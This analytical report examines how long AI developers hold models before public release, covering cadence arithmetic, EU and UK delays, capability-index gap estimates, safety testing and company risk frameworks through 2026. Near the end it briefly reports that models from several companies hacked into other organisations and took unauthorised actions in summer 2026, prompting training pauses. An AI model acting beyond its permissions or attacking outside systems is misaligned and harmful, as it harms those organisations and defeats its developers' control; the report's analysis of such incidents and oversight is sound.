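When the wait stays the same, the last term is zero, so the length of the wait doesn't affect the cadence. A constant wait of seven months gives the same cadence as a constant wait of one day.

A change in the wait affects the release rate only briefly. Suppose that on 1 August the developer cuts its wait from seven months to two. It can now release every model finished by 1 June, so A to F all come out on the same day. Model G, finished on 1 July, follows on 1 September, and after that the public gets one model a month, as before. In practice the developer would probably release only F, and the public would see one unusually large improvement instead of a burst of releases.

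This limits what we can learn about caution from the industry counts. The wait between finishing a model and releasing it can't fall below zero, so a company can't keep speeding up its releases for years by shortening that wait. If it keeps releasing models more often, it must be finishing more of them or releasing a larger share of those it finishes. The fall from 38 days to 8 in Segreto's figures is therefore mainly evidence of faster production and more competitors. Waits may have shortened or lengthened over the same years.

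Google's burst of releases in November 2026 is just as ambiguous. Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon came out within nine days. Google may have been clearing a backlog, or it may have planned the models as a family and finished them together. Selected testers had Carbon about two weeks before the public did, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026), but we would need to know when Google finished the model to work out how long it waited to release it.

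### Delays in the EU and UK

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For each release, the researchers checked whether the model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence. The report has not been formally peer reviewed.

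They found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. Most of the best models still arrived on time. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model on Epoch's capability index, and the EU waited only once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 71 days longer to reach Europeans through its web app, though European developers could use it through the API from the first day.

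The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release. Data protection law seems to have been the main obstacle, especially the question of whether companies may train models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more problems than text-only models. The UK has broadly similar data protection law, so the researchers attributed the EU's higher rate to tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Nine other cases had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

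They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases. This is a weak test of the Act, because its rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the dataset, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none in the EU or UK for models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that regulators had made the rules clearer and that companies had built up legal departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere. Fewer delays therefore don't necessarily mean that companies had become less cautious about legal exposure. A company could be just as afraid of breaking the law and still release sooner because it now knew what the law required.

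The dataset also measures delays from the American release. If a company finished a model in January and released it in the United States, the EU and the UK on the same day in August, the dataset would show no delay, even though everyone had waited seven months. A model never released anywhere would not appear in the data.

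## Dating the gap between a working model and its release

To measure the full release lag, we need to know when the developer first had a working model, and companies rarely disclose that date. For a few models, we can at least estimate it from a company document, a leak or an executive's remark. The lag seems to have shortened since 2022, but models now improve so much faster that the public may be about as far behind in capability as it was then.

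### Models with a datable start

The start events in this table differ, so the lags are not directly comparable.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Announcement, May 2021 | Bard opens, March 2023 | About 22 months | Firm dates, but the model worked before Google announced it |
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | General release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Good, but the start is early |
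| o1 | Reports of "Q*", November 2023 | Preview release, 12 September 2024 | At most about 10 months | Upper bound; Q* was a method |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Training", January to April 2024 | 20 June or 22 October 2024 | 2 to 5 or 6 to 9 months | Weak |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Result announced, July 2025 | No clear date | Months | Open-ended |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Restricted release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Good |
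| Mythos-class model | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days | Firm dates, but two different models |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Access for selected testers, autumn 2026 | General release, 10 November 2026 | At least 2 weeks | Lower bound |

The GPT-4 and o1 estimates come from Buck and Anders's Redwood Research post on what insiders at AI companies know. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Counting from the end of pretraining overstates the lag, because the developer still has to train a pretrained model to follow instructions before it works as a chatbot, and OpenAI also spent part of those months on safety testing. Some people were also using GPT-4 a month before its release, through Microsoft's limited preview of its Bing chatbot.

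OpenAI's o1 was its first model to reason through a problem at length before answering. Buck and Anders trace it to Q*, a project that existed by November 2023, and conclude that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. But OpenAI still had to turn the method into a model it could sell, so it must have held the finished o1 for less than ten months, perhaps much less.

The wait for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have been anywhere from two to nine months. That range is based on one remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that Sonnet's training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of the model by then, and Amodei didn't make clear which one he meant or whether "training" included the stages after pretraining. The range is too wide to tell whether Anthropic was faster or slower than OpenAI had been with GPT-4.

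OpenAI's olympiad model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Acharya and Delaney wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI would not release it for months. It has no clear release date, because a later model can match its result without being the same model. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), however, call it a version of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. If so, the lag was a matter of weeks. But they mention the model only in passing, while Acharya and Delaney were writing specifically about unreleased models, so the longer lag is more likely.

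The gap for Mythos Preview has the best-documented start. According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, early signs in training worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. Anthropic had never done this before. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026. A small group of partners got access on 7 April, but Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because of its hacking abilities.

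On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as the first Mythos-class model for general use. Fable 5 is one of two configurations of a new model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release, and the public never got Mythos Preview itself. The 105 days therefore measure how long the public waited for a Mythos-class model. The gap for Fable 5 itself was presumably shorter, although staff were using a nearly final version for daily work before the release.

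### Why the dated cases are unusual

Companies tend to disclose dates like these when something unusual has happened. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's timetable while explaining why, for the first time, it was publishing a system card for a model it wasn't putting on general sale. OpenAI announced its olympiad model long before it had a product to sell because the model had won a gold medal. Amodei said when Sonnet was trained in an essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek and export controls.

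Nobody has a reason to publish the history of an ordinary model that passes its tests and goes on sale three weeks later, so the table probably overstates the typical wait. A shorter wait would fit Buck's view that competition now makes companies release quickly.

An average of completed waits is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out models that are still unreleased, which are likely to include those with the longest waits. An average calculated in September 2025 would have left out the olympiad model, which OpenAI was still holding back. Shelved models such as Gemini 3.5 Pro never enter the average.

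Comparing GPT-4 with Mythos avoids some of this bias, because both were large advances that their developers held back for months. But they come from different companies, so a shorter wait at Anthropic in 2026 doesn't show that OpenAI's waits have shortened.

### Converting months into capability

A month's delay now keeps more capability from the public than a month's delay did in 2022. We can measure the difference with Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI analysed 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and identified 17 record scores over time. It then fitted two straight lines to those records, joined at the date that gave the best fit.

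The best-fitting date for the change was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year afterwards (13 to 18). The date is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, two lines did better than a single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. Epoch AI didn't test a smoothly accelerating curve, so the speed-up may have been more gradual than two straight lines suggest.

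If progress and waits are both steady, the average internal-public gap is:

gap in points = points gained per year × wait in years

With the rates rounded to 8 and 15, the two cases come out like this:

- GPT-4: 8 × 7/12 = 4.7 points
- Mythos class: 15 × 105/365 = 4.3 points

The wait halved, but the gap shrank by less than a tenth because progress had nearly doubled in speed.

The formula gives an average because companies improve their models in jumps. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 12 months, each 8 points better than the last, and always waits 7 months to release it. Its best internal model is 8 points ahead of its public one for 7 months of each year. For the other 5 months they are the same model, so the gap averages 4.7 points over the year.

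The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Change to the calculation | GPT-4 gap | Mythos-class gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Use the ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals | 3.5 to 6.4 | 3.7 to 5.2 |
| Start the Mythos clock two months earlier | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Stop both clocks at restricted release | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Keep progress at 8 points a year throughout | 4.7 | 2.3 |

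The choice of start and end dates matters more than the uncertainty about the rate. The gap for GPT-4 starts at the end of pretraining, while the gap for Mythos starts when staff got a usable model, after at least some further training. Anthropic hasn't said when pretraining ended, so the two extra months in the third row are only a guess at how to make the cases comparable. With that correction, the gap grew by almost half. If the gap ends at restricted release instead, it shrank by more than half, since Microsoft's testers had GPT-4 after about six months and Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview after six weeks. But restricted release gave the public much less access in 2026, because Anthropic chose its partners for defensive security work, whereas Bing's preview took ordinary users from a waiting list.

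The calculation also assumes that models improve at the same rate inside companies as outside. Epoch AI's dates are mostly release dates, so shorter waits before release would make public progress look faster. If waits fell from 7 months to 3.5 over two years, the public would receive 27.5 months of internal progress in 24 months, and the measured rate would be about 15% too high. A measured rate of 15 points a year would then mean about 13 inside the companies, and the Mythos-class gap would be 3.8 points instead of 4.3. Shorter waits can therefore explain only a small part of the measured acceleration.

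### Comparing test scores directly

Test scores give a second way to measure the gap that doesn't assume a rate of progress. Just before a release, the gap between a developer's internal and public models must be at least the difference in score between the new model and the best one it already offered. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-3.5 scored 118.6, so OpenAI's gap was at least 7.2 points just before GPT-4's release. If the gap was that large for seven months of the year between the two models, it averaged 4.2 points over the year, close to the 4.7 from the formula. The agreement may be partly luck, because each score's 90% interval is about 18 points wide.

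This method works for any release with a score, so it partly avoids the bias towards models with unusual histories. OpenAI's first public version of o1 scored 6.3 points above the company's previous best, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.8 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored little more than 1 point above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Frequent releases keep these jumps small, even if each model was finished long before its release. The jump is also only a minimum, since a company may have a better model that it isn't releasing, as OpenAI apparently did, at least in mathematics, when GPT-5 came out.

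The index gives no sign that, before ChatGPT, Google was hiding a model far ahead of what outsiders could already use. PaLM, a large model that Google described in April 2022 and did not release, scored 114.6. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had offered to developers since March 2022, scored 118.6, but the uncertainty is too wide to say which was better. Google's caution kept its models from the public for years, but the public probably missed out on much less capability than that delay suggests, because a rival was selling something comparable. However, the index doesn't measure how well a model holds a conversation, and it doesn't include LaMDA.

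For Mythos Preview, the scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses internal test results and isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post from a forecasting newsletter, gives scores of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, estimated from Anthropic's graph. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best public model when staff began using Mythos Preview, so the gap was about 8 points, or six months of progress at the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year.

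The post's title comes from a different calculation. Anthropic estimated that if its trend changed after Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, so two months at the new rate would equal 8.6 months at the old one. But two months at 67.4 points a year would add about 11 points, not 8, and the post includes a caveat that its reading of the graph may be off. The estimate also depends heavily on where the trend is assumed to change. Starting the faster trend one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, gives a new rate of only 28.8 points a year.

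The gap may also have been smaller than 8 points. In June, after recalculating all its scores with new data, Anthropic put the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95% interval from about 156 to 163. The early version that staff received in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic tested in April. According to the post, Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal tests than to public ones, which would inflate the score.

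Taken at face value, the gap was about 7 points before GPT-4's release and about 8 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By both methods, then, the gap in points changed little, even though one method gives averages and the other gives the size of the gap while it lasted. Measured in months of progress, the gap shrank from nearly 11 months (7.2 points at the rate of progress in GPT-4's time) to about six (8 points at the later rate).

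Part of the Mythos gap closed before June. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored in line with the older trend, about 3 points above Opus 4.6. That left a gap of roughly 5 points, and Fable 5 then closed most of it. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which scored 161.3, slightly above Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's safeguards pass any Fable 5 request that touches on hacking or high-risk biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Since June, the public has therefore had Mythos-level help with most work but much weaker help in the areas Anthropic considers most dangerous, and a single score doesn't capture that difference.

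### Expert estimates and forecasts

Buck and Anders tried to estimate how far ahead insiders are in what they know. Buck, who speaks for himself in the post, imagined having either a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise learn in the next *n* months or a job at a leading AI company, with the private information that comes with it. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were 2.5. That was close to the median view of the AI company staff he had asked, but he did no formal survey and wrote that he would like to see one.

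The 2.5 months can't go into the table of lags, because knowing about a model is different from being able to use it. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview six weeks after staff got it, and the public waited another two months for a comparable model. Buck also gave the most weight to knowledge of how companies train their models to be safe and how they prevent misuse, and less to early knowledge of what new models can do. He is unusually well informed for an outsider, so *n* would be larger for most people. But an employee learns the secrets of only one company and hears about the others much as Buck does.

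Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, made a guess about capability itself at the start of April 2026, days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that the best public models could complete tasks that take a person a bit over an hour 80% of the time, and that the best internal models could do the same for tasks that take a bit under two hours. That difference is less than one doubling, so if the task length doubles every three to four months, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the trend since 2024, the internal models were two or three months ahead. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview's lead is about twice that. Greenblatt offered his guess without supporting arguments and updated his views after the announcement.

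In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The interviewers asked whether companies would release systems that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep them internal. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company or government intervention.

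The paper's abstract reports that more of the participants, 17 of the 25, had a somewhat broader expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Neither figure represents AI researchers in general, because only 14% of those invited took part and the interviewers found 10 of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviewers also used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts into categories and didn't measure agreement between raters.

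The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Twelve mentioned the risk of helping competitors as a reason to hold a model back. Ten said that computing power spent on customers isn't available for research, and one of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. Ten mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release. One of these ten, a startup founder, thought that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because holding a model back is expensive for companies that have to raise another $20 billion every year.

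Acharya and Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in 2025 that systems considerably ahead of public ones were increasingly staying hidden inside companies. They said these hidden systems are the first to develop dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons design. Their leading example is the olympiad model. One model can show that companies have hidden systems ahead of public ones, but showing that this is increasing would take comparable cases from several years.

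Buck and Anders disagree with them. They expect the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, and they doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. Some of the disagreement goes away once we measure the gap in months and in points separately, as the GPT-4 and Mythos figures suggest. The two pairs of writers also have different models in mind. Most models may come out within weeks of passing their tests, while a few of the most capable stay internal for months.

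The disagreement is smaller over the longer term, because Buck expects a leader whose AI speeds up its research to release less. Field and colleagues asked about a similar situation, and Fable 5 is an early, partial test. Anthropic reported in June that AI was meaningfully accelerating its research and engineering, though by well under a factor of two overall, and it still put the model on general sale. But it added safeguards that pass requests for help building frontier language models to an older Opus model. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up rivals that might lack adequate safeguards. The restriction also protects Anthropic's lead, the motive that interview participants mentioned most often. Some participants had predicted this kind of compromise, in which a company sells a weaker version and keeps the full one for its own research.

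## Safety testing and company policies: what developers now do before release

Safety testing takes up part of the release lag. Some testers at OpenAI reportedly had less than a week in 2025, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2022. Over the same period, developers took on written policies, outside evaluators and legal duties that hardly existed when ChatGPT came out. Most of these add paperwork without delaying a release much, but the rules for the most dangerous models can cause longer delays.

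### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The often-quoted six months of work on GPT-4 covered more than testing. Fortune (2023) described them as a period of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) for both safety and ease of use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites GPT-4's system card as evidence that the model was available inside OpenAI for six months before release.

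OpenAI spent some of that time fixing what testers found. It had recruited a red team, a group of people who try to make a model misbehave. One member, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Financial Times (2023) that she hadn't expected such detailed instructions when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. She and other security testers saw the model's replies become considerably safer over the testing period.

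Two years later the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The article, which Goldbach (2025) reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, relied on eight people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, had less than a week, and people familiar with the matter blamed competition. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test could easily have missed them, although later testers know where to look.

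The two figures measure different things. GPT-4's whole testing period lasted six months, while "less than a week" is how long some of o3's testers had. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in mid-April 2025, so the public still waited nearly four months. Testing delays a release only when everything else is ready first. If finishing the product takes eight weeks and testing takes six weeks alongside it, cutting the tests to one week doesn't make the release any earlier.

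OpenAI didn't deny that testing had become quicker. It credited efficiencies, including automated tests, and said it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The fall in testing time is therefore fairly well established. The claim that tests became less thorough is less well supported, because it comes from anonymous sources in one newspaper. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeat that report without independently confirming it.

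### Less time per model or less testing overall?

A company can spend less time on each model and still do more testing overall. Suppose 10 people test a single model for 26 weeks in one year, or 260 person-weeks. The next year, 40 people test ten models for a week each, or 400 person-weeks. The calendar time spent testing each model has fallen by 96%, but total testing has risen by about half. Whether 40 person-weeks per model is enough depends on how much work the testers can reuse from one model to the next. They can reuse most of it for a small update, but much less for a model with new abilities.

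Automation makes calendar time an even poorer guide to how much testing was done, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes two kinds of test. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations". "Deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, happen when the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, wants more evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that keep up. If OpenAI follows this plan, most models should have short waits before release and a few long ones.

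OpenAI had promised to fine-tune versions of its models for misuse, for example on virology data, and test how much they could help a determined attacker. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only in a limited way and with an older model. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gave such a result for the older GPT-4o but for no newer model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that companies that skip these tests could be underestimating the worst risks of their models.

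The new Preparedness Framework, which came out within days of the article, says testing should match the access users will have, for example by including fine-tuning when OpenAI plans to publish a model's parameters. This approach is defensible, because outsiders can't freely retrain a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. But it probably means less testing of closed models than the earlier promise implied.

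The framework also now tracks AI self-improvement as a separate category. It no longer tracks persuasion, as *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports. OpenAI argued that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company still has usage rules against political manipulation, but a high persuasion score can no longer delay a release under this policy.

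Developers can also shorten the release lag without testing less by testing a near-final version of the model, or checkpoint, while they finish training it. However, the tests may miss the effects of later changes. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models.

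### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety documentation

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about publishing test results. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 as a free "experimental" version, but didn't publish a model card (Google's equivalent of a system card) until mid-April.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers voluntarily committed to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to be open about the results. In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking this commitment by letting the public use a leading model for weeks without saying how it had tested the model.

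Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models. It had said in the spring that the experimental release was for collecting feedback and that a model card would follow once the model was generally available. Google didn't release a stable version until 17 June, so the card came out two months early by that standard. Critics counted from the experimental release and considered the card three weeks late.

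The critics have the stronger argument about what counts as a release, because anyone could use the experimental version, and calling it experimental didn't make it less dangerous. But publishing the documentation late doesn't show that Google skipped tests. Google said it had tested the model before opening it to the public, and nobody in the dispute showed otherwise. If the card was all that was missing, Google could have kept its promise by waiting three weeks or by writing the card sooner.

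### Policies that depend on competitors

All three leading American developers now have policies under which their caution depends partly on what competitors do.

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its own safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

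The stated reason is that a rival's unguarded model limits how much harm OpenAI's safeguards can prevent. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 80 of those 90 switch to it. OpenAI's safeguards now stop only 10 people, but they take as much time and money as before.

The reasoning is sound for one company taking its rivals' behaviour as given, but it works less well if every company adopts it. Each company only has to be more careful than the developer whose release triggered the clause, so several companies following the same rule could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful developer. Having to announce the change offers some protection, because customers and governments could object.

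A less noticed passage of the framework carries no such duty. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for any release, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. Competitors can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a broader criticism. It finds the new version better organised than the old one, but argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

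Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

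This is close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model of an AI race predicts, in which the leading team can take more precautions the further ahead it is. The policy is also hard to apply, because companies don't publish the capabilities of their unreleased models, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can easily tell how large Anthropic's lead is.

The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry. Google says that these would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, and that whether it follows the framework's protocols may depend on whether others do. This is the loosest of the three conditions because Google can cite the general behaviour of the industry, while OpenAI has to point to a particular release and make an announcement.

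These clauses weaken the case for expecting caution to last, because a company that still takes the risks seriously can now release a model without breaking its own policy. But the wording of a policy doesn't predict behaviour very well. Anthropic's staff got their first version of Mythos Preview on the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect, and six weeks later Anthropic withheld the model from general sale. Perhaps it was able to do so because Mythos Preview had put it ahead of its competitors, and the new policy still leaves the most room for a pause when the company is ahead.

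### What has been added since 2022

When ChatGPT came out, no leading developer had published a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that would require extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework now has two. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards are good enough. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified them.

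In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements that let four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they would get source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with staff, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the arrangement a pilot.

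The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they will have less than the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

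The law now requires some disclosure too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use every quarter, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects certain employees who report dangers. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers who follow the accompanying code of practice must produce a detailed report on each of their riskiest models when they put it on the market, and assess it again if its capabilities change in ways the developer considers material.

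In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet these requirements. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the company's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths. The new framework requires tests before release and prohibits releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI decides what level is acceptable and takes advice from outside experts when it thinks this is appropriate.

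### Do these measures delay releases?

| Measure | When it applies | Effect on the release lag |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Before each covered release | Days at most, and none if they run alongside other work |
| High threshold | Before release | Lasts until safeguards are good enough; short if the company can reuse old ones |
| Critical threshold | During development | Potentially long, since it can stop work on the model itself |
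| System card or model card | Around the release date | Slight |
| Evaluators inside the company | During training and internal use | Slight, unless they find something serious |
| California's SB 53 | At release and at regular intervals | Slight; the state doesn't approve releases |
| EU code of practice | When a model goes on the market | Slight for a company that has already done the tests |

Neither California nor the EU requires AI developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine. A developer can release a model once it has done its tests and written its reports. That fits GovAI's finding that data protection law, not the AI Act, was the main obstacle to European releases.

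Disclosure could still slow releases indirectly. A company that has to describe its tests in public has a reason to do them properly, and courts and journalists can hold it to the promises it publishes. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Even if OpenAI wins, suits like this can raise H, the expected harm in the release rule.

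Capability thresholds have already delayed some work. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused some of the work on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September and said the model needed stronger safeguards. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The threshold therefore led OpenAI to pause work and add safeguards, but it didn't hold the company to a rule fixed in advance.

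OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's use of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next stage. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI acknowledged these measures slow its releases but said they give it more confidence to proceed. OpenAI gave no figure for the delay. A company under pressure from competitors gains little by exaggerating its delays to customers, though it may want to look careful to regulators.

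The new rules could also widen the gap between companies' internal and public models. Kwon and Casper point out that most legal duties begin when a company releases a model to outsiders, and that internal models get much less scrutiny. SB 53 does cover internal use, but the state has no independent way to check what companies report. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. On one reading, it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and a developer could try to describe automated AI research that way. If regulators accepted that, a company could avoid most of the EU's duties, and keep its lead, by using its best model for research and not selling it.

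## Models withheld or delayed in 2026: has caution returned?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all held back capable models in 2026, mostly because the models were good at hacking or had acted without permission. Caution returned, but only for some models and usually for weeks or a few months. Google kept LaMDA from the public for about 22 months after announcing it, while the longest completed delay of 2026, for Anthropic's Mythos-class models, lasted 105 days.

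The table lists the main cases in date order. The delays start from different events, so their lengths are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Delay begins | Release to the public | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos class | Staff use, 24 February | Fable 5, 9 June | 105 days | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI flags hacking risk, 7 August | Begins 3 September | 27 days | OpenAI |
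| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelves it, 28 September | October launch cancelled | Open-ended | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announcement, 30 September | 13 October | 13 days | Google |
| New Anthropic frontier models | Some time before 30 November | When misuse detection improves | Open-ended | Anthropic |

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Anthropic voluntarily limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. But according to the software blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

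Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. The public's wait ended on 9 June, when Fable 5 became available for most tasks, though not for hacking.

The caution over GPT-5.6 came from the US government, which had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners. Refusing even an informal request could worsen a company's relations with a government that can regulate it, which makes an immediate wide release less attractive. The length of the delay then depends partly on officials, so it could last longer than the company would choose. But other developers can take advantage of the delay unless officials ask the same of them.

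### OpenAI's Astra models

The summer's security incidents set off most of the later delays. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases, all made public between 21 July and 18 September, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google hacked into other organisations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training, and that Anthropic then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their previous work, but that neither company was stopping entirely.

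OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. It began releasing the model 27 days later, to selected organisations first, and limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers. Google released two Flash models in those four weeks but no flagship, which would have put more pressure on OpenAI. The wait did OpenAI little visible commercial harm. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts Astra's quality among the reasons for Anthropic's poor third quarter.

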